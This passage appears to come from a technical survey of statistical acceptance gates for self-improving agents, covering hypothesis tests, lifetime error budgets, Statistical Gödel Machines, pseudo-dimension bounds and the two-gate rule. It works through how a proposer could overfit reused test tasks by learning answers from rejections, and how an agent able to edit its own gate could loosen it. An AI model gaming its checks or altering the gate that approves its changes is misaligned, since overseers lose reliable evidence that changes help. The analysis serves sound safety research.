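If each answer is either right or wrong, the gate can use an exact test instead. The test drops the tasks that both programs get right or both get wrong, and counts how many of the rest the candidate wins. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, its chance of winning each remaining task is at most 50%. Fifteen wins out of 20 would pass at the 5% level, because 20 fair coin tosses produce 15 or more heads only about 2% of the time.

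### Rare disasters and very long runs

Suppose a candidate does slightly better than the incumbent on 99% of tasks but fails disastrously on the other 1%. A test of 100 tasks includes none of the disastrous ones with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, and the candidate then looks better on every task. The gate must test 299 tasks to have a 95% chance of including at least one disaster. If disasters happen on one task in a million, it must test about three million.

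A gate that uses Hoeffding's inequality is protected from this mistake because its radius for 100 tasks is 0.24, which is larger than a slight advantage. A gate that estimates the spread from the sample is much less protected. The earlier candidate, which takes 5 seconds on most tasks and 1,000 seconds on 1% of them, saves exactly 5 seconds on every ordinary task, so a sample without slow tasks shows no variation. This candidate has a worse mean time than the incumbent, but COMPOSER's criterion, with an intended error rate of 10%, would accept it after four tasks with probability 0.99^4, or about 96%.

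If running time has no limit, no number of test tasks can guarantee that a change lowers the mean. For example, if one task in 100,000 takes a billion seconds, such tasks add 10,000 seconds to the mean, but a test of 2,400 tasks has about a 98% chance of including none of them.

The gate can deal with this by stopping every run at a cutoff of K seconds. The differences in running time then lie between −K and K, and a radius of r seconds requires 2K² × ln(1/δ)/r² tasks. For a radius of 5 seconds and an error probability δ of 5%, that is about 2,400 tasks with a cutoff of 100 seconds and about 240,000 tasks with a cutoff of 1,000 seconds. The guarantee covers only the score computed with the cutoff, so a series of changes can raise that score while the true score falls. Wu and colleagues warn more generally that clipping extreme results can change the sign of an average.

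Alternatively, the agent can limit how common long runs are by assuming that the standard deviation of the differences is at most σ. Chebyshev's inequality then shows that σ²/(δr²) tasks are enough. With σ = 100 seconds and the same radius and error, that is 8,000 tasks. But the tests can't confirm this bound, because they may miss the long runs that would push the standard deviation above σ.

### Spreading the risk over many decisions

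A self-improving agent may test many candidate changes. If it tests 20 useless ones, each on new tasks and each with a 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

To control this, the agent can fix an error budget δ for its whole life and allow the ith decision an error of

δ_i = 6δ / (π²i²)

Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, these allowances add up to δ even if the series never ends. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the probability of ever accepting a candidate that isn't an improvement is at most δ. PALO's criterion contains π² because it uses the same sum.

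The later decisions need larger tests, but the number of tasks grows slowly. With a total budget of 5% and a radius of 0.05, the requirements are:

| Decision | Error allowed | Test tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.0% | 2,800 |
| 10th | 0.030% | 6,500 |
| 100th | 0.00030% | 10,200 |
| 1,000th | 0.0000030% | 13,800 |

The first 100 decisions need about 860,000 tasks in total. An agent that knows it will make at most 100 decisions can allow each an error of δ/100. Each decision then takes about 6,100 tasks, for a total of 610,000.

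The agent has to count rejections as decisions, since every test gives a bad candidate a chance to pass. It also can't keep extending a failed test until the candidate passes. If the gate repeats the fixed-sample test after each new task, even a candidate with no average effect will eventually pass, provided its results vary from task to task.

The agent could make acceptance easier by requiring only that a candidate be at most 0.01 worse than the incumbent. But 20 such changes could lower the score by 0.2 even if the gate made no errors. This kind of gradual decline is called *bio-creep*. Wu and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon that examines it in updates to medical prediction software.

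### Reusing test tasks

Hoeffding's inequality applies only if the proposer chooses a candidate before the gate draws the test tasks. If the gate reuses its tasks, a proposer that learns from earlier results can fit a candidate to them.

Suppose the gate has 2,400 yes-or-no questions, and the incumbent answers 60% of them correctly. The proposer can see the questions and each candidate's score, but not the correct answers. It offers a candidate that reverses the incumbent's answer to the first question and otherwise behaves the same. The gate rejects it, but the score shows whether the new answer was right. After 800 such rejections, each for a different question, the proposer has identified about 320 questions that the incumbent gets wrong. It then offers a candidate with these corrections stored in a table.

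This candidate's test score is about 0.133 higher than the incumbent's. The error allowance for the 801st decision requires an advantage of only 0.119, so the gate accepts the candidate. If the agent's real questions come from a vast range, the table almost never helps. Reducing the error allowance didn't prevent this mistake, because the allowance is valid only if each candidate is independent of the random choice of test questions.

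The simplest remedy is to draw new tasks for every decision. COMPOSER does something similar by going through its training problems only once. Alternatively, a bound that covers every program the proposer could produce would allow some reuse of tasks.

When new tasks are scarce, the gate can draw a new random sample from a fixed pool for each decision. Wu and colleagues prove that this is valid even if some of the tasks appeared in earlier samples. Once the proposer has chosen a candidate, its average advantage across the whole pool is fixed, and independent draws give an unbiased estimate of it. But the guarantee covers only the pool. In the example with 2,400 questions, the stored answers improve the candidate's score on the pool, so a correct gate should accept it.

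### Statistical Gödel Machines

Wu and colleagues first proposed *Statistical Gödel Machines*, or SGM, in October 2025. Their design replaces the Gödel machine's formal proof with a statistical test and strictly separates the search for a candidate from the test that confirms it:

1. The proposer generates candidates and can compare them on development tasks as often as it likes.
2. The proposer selects one candidate. The agent then fixes the candidate, the incumbent, the score, the method of drawing test tasks and the test itself.
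3. Before seeing any test results, the gate sets aside part of the error budget, α_k, for this attempt.
4. The gate runs the test on newly drawn tasks and replaces the incumbent only if the candidate passes.
5. The gate records the result and the budget used. It doesn't restore the budget after a rejection or an interruption.

The central theorem states that the probability that the agent ever accepts a candidate that isn't an improvement is at most δ if two conditions hold. First, given everything that happened before attempt k, a candidate that isn't an improvement must pass the test with probability at most α_k. Second, the α_k must add up to at most δ, however the search goes. The proof averages each α_k over the possible histories and adds up the results. The attempts don't have to be independent, so the proposer can use everything it has learned from earlier tests.

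If the scoring method stays the same and the agent adopts only changes that pass the test, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted change raises the score. Wu and colleagues say that the theorem combines established statistical tools and that earlier work had already used tests to approve repeated changes.

A method based on betting allows the gate to stop a test early. A hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and stakes a fraction λ of the money on the candidate before each task. If the difference between the programs on that task is X, the money is multiplied by 1 + λX. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the expected amount never grows, and a theorem by Jean Ville shows that the probability of ever reaching $1/α is at most α. The gate can therefore check after every task and accept the candidate as soon as the gambler has that much. With α = 5% and λ = 0.2, the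 target is $20, which takes at least 17 tasks to reach.

The choice of λ affects which improvements the gate can detect. If every difference is either +1 or −1, a gambler with λ = 0.2 tends to lose money unless the candidate's true advantage is above about 0.1. Wu and colleagues also use mixtures of several values of λ, but a mixture isn't always more likely to detect small gains.

### What the test assumes and what it gives up

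SGM needs a supply of test tasks from the right distribution, rather than the axioms about its environment that a Gödel machine needs. It can accept improvements that have no proof, but with some chance of error. Its test is also narrower than the Gödel machine's because it doesn't compare switching now with continuing to search, so SGM may adopt a small improvement that makes a larger one harder to reach.

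SGM also has to protect its gate from the agent, whereas a Gödel machine could rewrite its own. The agent can change its model, training method or task code, but not the test, the score, the access to test data or the record of the error budget. A change to the gate needs a separate justification because the existing certificates don't cover it.

The agent also has to test what it intends to adopt. Suppose it lowers its learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes a model, and the resulting model does better on new images. That is evidence for keeping the model, but it doesn't show that the lower learning rate would usually produce better models, since this one may have benefited from a lucky training run. Certifying the training method would require repeating the training several times with each learning rate and comparing the results.

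If the task distribution changes, the agent needs a new argument that its test tasks are representative. The theorem also doesn't limit how harmful a wrongly accepted change can be, beyond the limits built into the score.

### The cost of avoiding mistakes

Wu and colleagues tested SGM on a small numerical problem where they could calculate every program's true score. Each program estimates the area under a curve by dividing it into intervals, and a candidate changes the number of intervals. The score is the share of 36 curves for which the estimate is accurate enough. The agent starts at 47.2% and considers 40 changes in each run. With an error tolerance of 0.001, the averages over 2,000 runs were:

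| Gate | Runs with a wrong acceptance | Final score | Task comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-task screen only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screen, then a 5% test each time | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screen, then SGM with a total budget of 5% | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |

SGM prevented the screen's mistakes, but it raised the final score by less than two percentage points and took about nine times as many comparisons as the screen. The ordinary 5% test did just as well as SGM with slightly fewer comparisons. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the screen made no wrong acceptances and reached the same final score as SGM with less than a third of the comparisons.

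The error budget made more difference in simulations where candidates had positive, negative or zero effects. Separate 5% tests led to a wrong acceptance in between 3.4% and 4.0% of runs, compared with at most 0.2% for SGM. Nearly all of the mistakes SGM prevented were acceptances of changes with no effect. Even with separate tests, a harmful change was accepted in at most one run in 2,000.

SGM also rejected many useful changes, so this agent missed much of the possible improvement in order to avoid harmless mistakes. In a setting where the largest possible gain was 0.10, SGM accepted an average of 0.32 useful changes per run, compared with 1.30 for separate tests, and its final score rose only about a quarter as much. By the tenth test, it had less than a 5% chance of accepting a true gain of 0.10 with up to 512 observations. No other test with the same error allowance and number of observations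 could have raised that chance above about 15%.

In a third experiment, Wu and colleagues used SGM to train an image classifier on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. The proposer trained three copies of the current model, each at a different learning rate, and selected the one that did best on development images. The gate then compared that copy with the current model on 25,000 random draws from a pool of about 50,000 other images.

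On the first attempt, only the candidate was right on 3,941 draws, and only the incumbent was right on 954. The gate accepted the candidate, which raised accuracy on 12,804 separate images from 65.4% to 77.4%. Training continued from this model, and the next candidate was 0.43 percentage points better on the development images. But in its confirmation test, only the candidate was right on 401 draws, and only the incumbent was right on 405, so the gate rejected it. On the separate images, this candidate was only 0.04 percentage points better than the incumbent.

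This experiment shows the full process working on a real model, but two decisions are too few to check the long-run error rate. An ordinary 5% test would have led to the same decisions. Wu and colleagues no longer count some earlier results, on image classification and a simulated Moon landing, as certified improvements, because the lower confidence bounds in the original graphs were below zero.

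They also prove that, under certain conditions, an agent of this kind will eventually stop accepting changes. Suppose each test uses at most N new observations, each either +1 or −1. Any particular sequence of results is at most 2^N times as likely for a real improvement as for a candidate with no effect. If the k-th test would accept a candidate with no effect with probability at most α_k, it accepts any improvement with probability at most 2^N × α_k. Since the α_k add up to at most δ, the expected number of accepted changes over the agent's lifetime is at most 2^N × δ. This bound is finite, so the changes eventually stop, but for N = 512 it is too large to predict when. To keep improving forever, the agent would have to use larger tests over time or find another valid source of evidence.

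## Choosing among many possible changes

If the proposer offers thousands of candidates, a gate that draws new test tasks for every decision soon runs out of tasks. Running all the candidates on one sample and keeping the best uses fewer tasks, but the best result in a large group is partly due to luck, so the agent needs a guarantee that covers every candidate at once.

### Why the winner looks too good

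Suppose the incumbent answers 60% of questions correctly, and the proposer offers 1,000 candidates that are equally accurate but make unrelated mistakes. The agent tests them all on the same 100 questions. Most score between 55% and 65%, but the best scores about 75%. If the agent treated that score as if it had tested only one candidate, it would expect a large gain from switching, even though the candidate is no more accurate than the incumbent.

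*Uniform convergence* prevents this mistake. It means that, with high probability, the sample averages of all programs in a set are within ε of their true scores J. When this holds, let p be the program with the best sample average and q the program with the best true score. The sample average of p is at least as high as that of q, which is at most ε below q's true score. Since p's true score is at most ε below its own sample average, p is at most 2ε worse than q, the best program in the set.

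For N programs with utilities between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives uniform convergence with probability at least 1 − δ if the sample contains

m = ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²)

tasks. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 5%, that is about 740 tasks for one program, 2,100 for a thousand programs and 3,500 for a million. In the example with 100 questions, the formula gives ε = 0.23, so a lead of 15 percentage points is no evidence of an improvement.

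If the incumbent is in the set, the winner is at most 2ε worse than the incumbent. The gate guarantees that the winner is better only if it requires a lead of more than 2ε on the sample.

### Families with infinitely many programs

A program with an adjustable number, such as a time limit, has infinitely many versions, so the formula above requires infinitely many tasks. But on any sample of tasks, many of these versions behave identically. Learning theory therefore replaces the number of programs with a measure of how many different patterns of results they can produce.

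This measure is defined using a set of tasks, each with a pass mark. Each program in the family produces a pattern of passes and failures on those tasks. If the programs in the family together produce every possible pattern, the family *shatters* the tasks. The *pseudo-dimension* of the family is the size of the largest set of tasks it shatters under some choice of pass marks.

For example, suppose a solver stops after c seconds, where c can be any positive number, and scores 1 if it solves a task and 0 otherwise. One task takes 3 seconds and another takes 8. As c rises, the solver solves neither task, then only the first, then both. No value of c lets the solver solve only the second, so the family can't shatter these two tasks, and the same is true of any other two. The family's pseudo-dimension is 1, although it contains infinitely many programs.

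At the other extreme, the class of all programs that store a table of answers to yes-or-no questions has infinite pseudo-dimension. For any set of questions and any pattern of right and wrong answers, some table produces that pattern. This explains how the proposer in the earlier example with 2,400 test questions could raise its score by storing corrections in a table without getting better at other questions.

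Gupta and Roughgarden (2015), in *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection*, apply this theory to choosing an algorithm. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which describes a guarantee that holds with high probability and allows a small error. They assume that the tasks are independent draws from an unknown distribution and that the cost of running any program on any task lies between 0 and H. If the family has pseudo-dimension d, uniform convergence needs at most

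m = C × (H/ε)² × ( d + ln(1/δ) )

tasks, where C is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. The agent can then choose the program with the lowest average cost on the sample, and its expected cost will be within 2ε of the lowest in the family.

As with the test of a single candidate, running time needs a cutoff, and a high cutoff requires many tasks. With a cutoff of 1,000 seconds and an error of 5 seconds, the agent needs 40,000 × C tasks for every unit of pseudo-dimension.

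### Tuning a greedy program

Gupta and Roughgarden's main example is a family of *greedy* programs, which make one choice at a time and never go back. In the knapsack problem, a program receives items with values and sizes and has to fit as much value as possible into a bag. A greedy program can give each item the score

value / size^ρ

and pack the items in order of score, skipping any that no longer fit. With ρ = 0 it packs the most valuable items first, and with ρ = 1 it packs those with the most value per unit of size.

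Suppose the bag holds 10 units. One task has an item of size 10 worth 12, and two items of size 5 worth 7 and 6. If ρ is below about 0.78, the program packs the large item and gets a value of 12. Above that, it packs the two small ones and gets 13. Another task has the same large item and an item of size 1 worth 3. If ρ is below about 0.60, the program packs the large item and gets 12. Above that, it packs the small item first, has no room for the large one and gets 3. The best value of ρ therefore depends on how often each kind of task occurs.

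The program's behaviour changes only when the scores of two items change order, and for any two items of different sizes this happens at exactly one value of ρ. A task with 100 items has 4,950 pairs, so s such tasks divide the range of ρ into at most 4,950s + 1 intervals. Within an interval, every version packs every bag the same way. Shattering s tasks requires 2^s different patterns, which is more than the number of intervals once s reaches 17. The pseudo-dimension is therefore at most 16, and in general it grows only logarithmically with the number of items.

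The same argument shows that the agent can find the best version on the sample in polynomial time by testing one value of ρ from each interval. Testing only round numbers such as 0.1 and 0.2 could miss the best version, because two almost equal values of ρ can fill the same bag with completely different items.

In 2016 the US Federal Communications Commission used a greedy program in an auction to buy back broadcasting licences from television stations. The program used a formula to weigh each station's value against the number of other stations it interfered with, and the designers chose this formula by trial and error on artificial examples. Gupta and Roughgarden suggest that their theorem justifies this method after the fact, since the formulas came from a simple family. But the guarantee applies only to tasks like the artificial examples, so the designers still had to judge whether those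 examples resembled the real auction.

An agent can also choose a different program for each task. SATzilla, which won several medals at the 2007 SAT Competition, measured features of a formula, predicted how long each of seven solvers would take, and ran the one with the shortest predicted time. If the features sort tasks into k types and the family of programs has pseudo-dimension d, the set of rules that assign a program to each type has pseudo-dimension at most kd. An agent that distinguishes 50 types may therefore need about 50 times as many tasks to choose reliably.

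All of these results require the tasks to come from a fixed distribution. Gupta and Roughgarden show that if an opponent can choose each task after studying the agent's learning method, then for some natural families of programs, no learning method can always come close to the average performance of the best single program. Tiny changes in a setting can have large effects, so the opponent can pick tasks on which the agent's choices perform badly.

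### Learning from solved problems

An agent that has examples of good solutions may not need to compare scores. *A Formal Framework for Speedup Learning from Problems and Solutions* (Tadepalli and Natarajan, 1996) studies agents that start with a slow program and learn a fast one from random problems that a teacher has solved. The teacher can be a person or the slow program itself. The agent searches a fixed set of N fast programs for one that gives the teacher's solution on every example.

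Suppose a program fails on more than a fraction ε of the problems the teacher can solve. The probability that it matches the teacher on m random examples is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Adding this up over N programs shows that

m = ( ln N + ln(1/δ) ) / ε

examples are enough to rule out all such programs with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million programs, with ε and δ both 5%, that is about 340 examples, a tenth of the number that uniform convergence needed. The agent saves so many because it assumes that some program in the set matches the teacher perfectly. It can then discard a program after a single mismatch and doesn't have to estimate how often each one fails.

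Tadepalli and Natarajan tested the method on calculus problems. Their program, SIMPLEX, learned when to apply each of 39 rules for solving and simplifying integrals. For each rule, it found the most specific description that covered all the expressions to which the teacher had applied that rule. For example, after the teacher had split the integrals of sin x + x² and cos x + sin x into two parts, SIMPLEX learned to split any integral of a trigonometric function plus a single term.

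After 30 examples, SIMPLEX gave exactly the teacher's solution on 99% of new problems. The conditions were favourable, since all the problems had the same narrow form. The teacher was also a program whose rules the same method had learned from 102 examples made by people, so the set almost certainly contained a program that matched the teacher, as assumed.

Their definition of improvement requires the learned program to run in polynomial time even in the worst case, on problems where the original program may take exponential time. This isn't the same as raising the performance score J. A change that reduced the running time from n³ to n² steps wouldn't count as an improvement, although it could greatly increase J. A learned program that did count could still have a lower J than the original on small problems, or if its failures lowered J a lot.

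### A sorter that is provably better on average

The self-improving sorter of Ailon and colleagues, which learns without a teacher, is the clearest example of a program that changes itself and has a proof that the change helps on average. The proof covers both the training phase and the running phase that follows.

For lists of 1,000 numbers, the sorter first merges ten lists into one sorted list of 10,000 numbers and keeps every tenth number as a divider. Each gap between dividers contains about ten of the sampled numbers, or one from each list on average, so about one number from a new list should also fall in each gap. Ailon and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected number in every gap is below a fixed constant, and so is the expected square of that number. Insertion sort's running time on a gap grows with the square of the number of items in it, so sorting within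 all the gaps takes time proportional to n, the length of the list, on average.

The sorter then builds a search tree for each position. Reaching a gap with probability p takes about log₂(1/p) comparisons, so the average number of comparisons for a position is the entropy of its gap plus a constant.

Building the trees takes about n^c lists, where the designer can choose any positive constant c. A smaller c reduces both the number of lists and the storage, which is about n^(1+c), but the expected running time can rise in proportion to 1/c. If a search tree doesn't contain the right gap, the sorter finds the gap by binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible gaps.

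To prove that the expected running time has order n + H, where H is the entropy of the sorted order, Ailon and colleagues compare the cost of the searches with H:

1. The total cost of the searches is about n plus the sum of the entropies for the separate positions.
2. Since the positions are independent, this sum equals the entropy of all the gaps taken together.
3. Anyone who knows the sorted order can find every gap by merging the list with the dividers, which takes a number of comparisons proportional to n. The gaps therefore contain little information beyond the sorted order, and their joint entropy is at most of order n + H.

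No sorter that works by comparisons can do much better. The yes-or-no results of its comparisons identify the order of the list, so Shannon's coding theorem implies that it needs at least H comparisons on average. Any sorter also needs about n steps to write out the list.

Merge sort takes about n log n comparisons on every list. If H grows more slowly than that, the trained sorter is provably better on average for long enough lists, by a factor that keeps increasing with n. The proof holds for every source with independent positions, so the agent doesn't have to know the source or test the new program against the old one. The only risk is the small chance that training fails.

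The second step requires independence. Suppose a hidden whole number between 1 and 1,000 determines the entire list, and the number at each position is spread evenly over all the gaps. H is then at most 10 bits, because there are only 1,000 possible lists. But the sorter searches for each number separately, at about 10 comparisons each, so it makes about 10,000 comparisons. A sorter that worked out the hidden number first would need only a small multiple of 1,000 steps. Cheng and colleagues use such hidden variables, after a training phase that takes polynomial time, but they must assume that the numbers depend on the hidden variable in a well-behaved way.

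A sorter for arbitrary sources would need exponential storage. Any one sorting procedure can be fast on only a limited share of the possible orders, so different sources require different procedures, and just recording which one to use would take exponentially many bits.

Gupta and Roughgarden separate two claims that the sorter's proof combines. The first, which requires independence, is that the family of sorters with dividers and search trees contains one that is close to optimal. The second is that the agent can learn which member of the family is best. They prove that the family's pseudo-dimension is at most of order n^(1+c), so about that many lists are enough to find a member nearly as good as the family's best for any source, even if the positions depend on each other. With dependent positions, however, the family's best member may be much slower than the best sorter of any kind.

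Assuming independence also reduces training. Ailon and colleagues need only about n^c lists, fewer by a factor of n, because each list provides information about all n search trees at once.

Ailon and colleagues prove a similar result for one geometry problem, computing a Delaunay triangulation, which joins points in a plane into a particular pattern of triangles. For most tasks, nobody knows of a family of programs that is both easy to learn and certain to contain a nearly optimal program.

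### Solvers with very long runs

Gupta and Roughgarden's bound requires a limit on running time, but solvers for hard problems may occasionally run for days. Kleinberg, Leyton-Brown and Lucier (2017), in *Efficiency Through Procrastination*, proposed a method called *structured procrastination* that deals with these runs by ignoring a small share of the slowest. A later version by Kleinberg, Lucier and colleagues (2019), in *Procrastinating with Confidence*, gives a precise definition. Let OPT be the lowest mean running time of any solver in the set. A solver is acceptable if some cutoff exists such that:

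- at most a share s of its runs take longer than the cutoff, and
- its mean running time, with every run stopped at the cutoff, is at most (1 + ε) × OPT.

The earlier candidate takes 5 seconds on 99% of tasks and 1,000 seconds on the rest, so its mean is 14.95 seconds. The incumbent always takes 10 seconds, so OPT is 10 seconds. If s is 1%, a cutoff of 5 seconds gives the candidate a mean of 5 seconds, which makes it acceptable even though its true mean is worse than the incumbent's. If s is 0.5%, the cutoff has to be at least 1,000 seconds, and the candidate is acceptable only if ε is at least 0.495. The method may return any acceptable solver, so an agent that uses this guarantee to approve changes has to choose s carefully.

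The method starts with a very short time limit for every solver, then repeats these steps:

1. Choose the solver that currently looks fastest.
2. Run it on a new task, or on the first task in its queue if enough tasks are already waiting.
3. If the run reaches its time limit, stop it, double the limit for that task and move the task to the back of the queue.

An hour-long run can therefore never delay the comparison when shorter runs would provide more information. A slow solver also gets little time, because others soon look better.

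The original method compared solvers by their average results so far, and it could take an extremely long time even when most solvers were obviously bad. The 2019 version uses a lower confidence bound, an estimate that is very likely to be below the solver's true mean. Every bound starts at the shortest possible running time. The method always runs the solver with the lowest bound, and doing so either raises that bound or confirms that the solver is fast. The method can return the solver that has started the most tasks at any time, since good solvers get more time and finish more runs.

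Showing that a solver is not acceptable takes time of order OPT/(ε²s). With ε = 0.1, s = 1% and an OPT of 10 seconds, that is 100,000 seconds (more than a day) times an unspecified constant. The factor of 1/s is there because the agent must see enough of the rare slow runs to measure their effect. A very bad solver takes less time to reject because the agent can use larger values of ε and s. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the total time is within logarithmic factors of what a checker would need if it already knew which solver was best and how easily it could reject each of the others.

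*LeapsAndBounds* (2018) took a different approach that removes a logarithmic factor from the original worst-case bound and needs no overall time limit. In the paper's own experiments tuning the SAT solver minisat, it finished much sooner than the original method. But the user must choose ε and s in advance without knowing how long the search will take, and stopping the search early gives no answer.

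These methods assume nothing about how the solvers in the set are related, so they have to consider each one. For an infinite set, *A Survey of Methods for Automated Algorithm Configuration* (2022) describes the weaker goal of matching the best solver that remains after excluding a small fraction of the very best. This is much like the limit γ in the earlier guarantee for random proposers.

Pseudo-dimension, by contrast, uses the structure of a particular family. In 2017 and 2018, Maria-Florina Balcan and her co-authors extended that approach to programs that cluster data, divide networks into parts or choose where to branch in a search tree.

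With a utility that falls over time, as Graham and colleagues recommend, the agent doesn't have to ignore slow runs. Their 2023 procedure also starts with short runs and lengthens them only when it can't yet rule out enough solvers. The most that unfinished runs could add to a solver's score is

(utility at the cutoff) × (share of runs still unfinished)

Suppose reward is discounted with a time constant of 100 seconds. If a solver finishes 99% of its runs within 300 seconds, it could gain at most 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 from the remaining 1%. The procedure adds this amount to the statistical uncertainty.

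### When the agent can enlarge its own choices

The results so far assume that the set of possible programs is fixed before the agent sees any data, but a self-modifying agent may add new kinds of program to the set as it runs. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, ask when such an agent can still learn reliably. Their agent predicts labels, such as "yes" or "no", from independent examples, and its loss is its error rate. For yes-or-no predictions, the counterpart of pseudo-dimension is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs to which programs in the set can assign every possible pattern of labels.

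The central idea is the *reachable envelope*, the set of all predictors the agent could adopt through any series of changes its rules allow. The main theorem states that the agent can learn this envelope reliably under every distribution if and only if the envelope's VC dimension is finite.

If the envelope's VC dimension is at most K, then by uniform convergence a single sample can estimate the error rate of every reachable predictor to within ε. The required sample size is proportional to K/ε², plus a term that depends on the permitted chance of failure. The order in which the agent makes its changes doesn't matter, because the guarantee covers every predictor it might end up with.

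If the VC dimension is infinite, no sample size is large enough. For any sample size m, there is a set of 2m inputs that predictors in the envelope can label in every possible way. Suppose these inputs are equally likely and a coin toss decides each label. After m examples, the agent has seen at most half of the inputs and can only guess the labels of the others. Its average error rate is therefore at least 25% whatever learning method it uses, even though some predictor in the envelope makes no errors.

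The theorem concerns the union of everything the agent can reach, so limiting the agent's options at each step isn't enough. Suppose each change replaces one fixed table of answers with another. At any moment the agent has only one predictor available, which has VC dimension 0. But if the agent could eventually reach any table, its envelope has infinite VC dimension.

Wang and colleagues also describe an agent that classifies numbers according to whether a polynomial is positive or negative. The agent can always fit its existing data at least as well by raising the polynomial's degree. A polynomial of degree 19 can fit any labels on 20 different numbers, including random labels. If the agent's utility rewards additional capacity and nothing limits the degree, the agent judges each increase beneficial, but the VC dimension grows without limit. The paper's proof that agents will destroy their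 own ability to learn depends on this explicit reward for capacity. An agent that valued only its fit to a fixed set of examples would have no reason to raise the degree further once it fitted them perfectly.

To stay within the safe region, Wang and colleagues propose a *two-gate rule*. Before seeing the validation data, the designer fixes a family of predictors with a VC dimension of at most K. The initial predictor has to belong to this family. The agent accepts a change only if it passes both gates:

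- The new set of available predictors lies inside the fixed family.
- The new predictor's error rate on the validation data is lower than the old one's by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the error that uniform convergence allows for the family and τ is a chosen margin.

The new predictor's true error rate is at most ε above its validation error, and the old predictor's is at most ε below its own. With high probability, every accepted change therefore lowers the true error rate by at least τ. This also limits the number of changes, so an agent that starts with an error rate of 30% and requires a margin of one percentage point can accept at most 30 changes.

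The agent can use the same validation data for any number of decisions without dividing an error budget between them. In the earlier example, a proposer learned from 800 rejections how to correct about 320 of 2,400 test questions, and gained 0.133. A family that allows corrections to any 320 questions has a VC dimension of at least 320. Ignoring constants, ε is then about √(320/2,400), or 0.37, so the second gate requires a gain of more than 0.7 and rejects the table of corrections. If the designer chooses a smaller K, the first gate rejects the table.

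A Statistical Gödel Machine can guarantee improvement without limiting capacity, because it tests each candidate on new tasks and estimates the difference between only two programs at a time. The theorem of Wang and colleagues concerns the stronger goal of coming close to the best predictor the agent could reach. Even the two-gate rule doesn't fully achieve this, since it compares the final predictor only with others in the last set the agent adopted, and a much better one may lie elsewhere in the fixed family.

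Both gates must also stay in force. If the agent can change the rule that approves changes, it may raise the limit on capacity to let through a change it prefers. Wang and colleagues say that the gate must be immutable or externally protected, or every change to it must preserve the limit. They don't claim to have solved the problem of how to protect the gate.

Removing capacity can also destroy the guarantee. The set of rules "answer yes if x is at least k", with one rule for each whole number k, has a VC dimension of only 1. But an agent that cuts its memory to N possible states can represent at most N of these rules. If the right rule isn't among them, more data won't help.

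On a real computer, the size of K matters more than whether capacity is finite or infinite. An agent whose program fits in one megabyte has at most 2^(8,000,000) possible programs, so the capacity of its envelope is always finite. With ε = 0.05, the formula for finite sets gives about 1.1 billion tasks for uniform convergence over all these programs. A useful limit has to be much lower, and the designer has to compute it for combinations of changes to code, memory and tools. Wang and colleagues leave open how to do this.

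Such limits may not always be necessary, because the bounds have to hold for every distribution, including one in which coin tosses determine the labels, and real tasks usually have more structure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern neural networks often do well with far less data than these bounds require. They reply that success with one large model doesn't ensure success for an agent that keeps enlarging its own model. That is correct, but it shows only that the agent lacks a guarantee for every distribution. The agent may still learn well on the tasks it faces.

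An assumption about the tasks can greatly reduce the amount of training data an agent needs. For the self-improving sorter, with lists of 1,000 numbers, the bound for arbitrary sources requires roughly 1,000 times as many training lists as the bound for sources that draw the number in each position independently. An agent that can justify such an assumption may safely consider a much larger family of changes than the two-gate rule would allow, but it loses the guarantee if the assumption is false.

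## Getting better at getting better

The gates described so far test how well a candidate does the agent's tasks. But once installed, a candidate also helps to produce the next one, and a program that is good at the tasks may be bad at producing successors. Recursive self-improvement depends on this second ability, according to a definition that *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* traces to Eliezer Yudkowsky.

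### A better worker with worse successors

Suppose program A solves 60% of its tasks and program B solves 50%. Both can try to rewrite themselves, and each successful rewrite raises the share of solved tasks by two percentage points. One in ten of A's attempts succeeds, compared with four in ten of B's. For simplicity, we assume that rewriting doesn't change these success rates. The expected results are:

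| Attempts made | Starting from A | Starting from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 50% |
| 10 | 62% | 58% |
| 20 | 64% | 66% |
| 50 | 70% | 90% |

B overtakes A at the 17th attempt, so keeping A is right if the agent has ten attempts left. But a gate that compares only task scores would never replace A with B, even if the agent had time for 50 attempts.

The answer also depends on whether the agent is working while it improves. If it does the same number of tasks after every attempt, starting from B gives a higher total only from the 33rd attempt onward, because B's early results are weaker. The original Gödel machine's utility covers all future reward, so in principle it accounts for these effects correctly. The performance score J leaves them out because it describes a single program that never changes again.

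### Programs that write programs

*A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) studies agents that judge programs only by what they lead to. The agent has a finite set of programs, each of which can write others in the set, and a score for each program. At every step, the current program writes a candidate, and the agent adopts it if it scores better than the current program. Wang proves results for the case where each program writes any given candidate with a fixed probability that doesn't depend on earlier steps.

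One program in the set is the target. The natural score for any other program is the expected number of attempts needed to reach the target from it, with lower scores being better. This definition looks circular, because the number of attempts depends on which candidates the agent accepts, and that depends on the scores. Wang proves that consistent scores nevertheless exist and that a computer can calculate them, working outwards from the target:

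1. Give the target a score of 0.
2. For each program without a score, calculate how many attempts it would need on average if the agent accepted only programs that already have scores.
3. Give the program with the lowest result that number as its score, then go back to step 2.

Each new score is at least as high as the one before, so programs that already have scores would never accept the new program, and their own scores stay correct.

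Wang's example has four programs, and program 1 is the target. Program 2 writes the target 75% of the time, so it needs 4/3 attempts on average. Program 3 writes each of the four equally often, so it would need four attempts on average if it had to write the target itself. But if it writes program 2 first, switching to program 2 is worthwhile, and this reduces the average to 8/3. Program 4 can't write the target at all, but it writes program 2 58% of the time, so reaching the target takes about 3.06 attempts on average. That is still fewer than the four program 3 would need without program 2.

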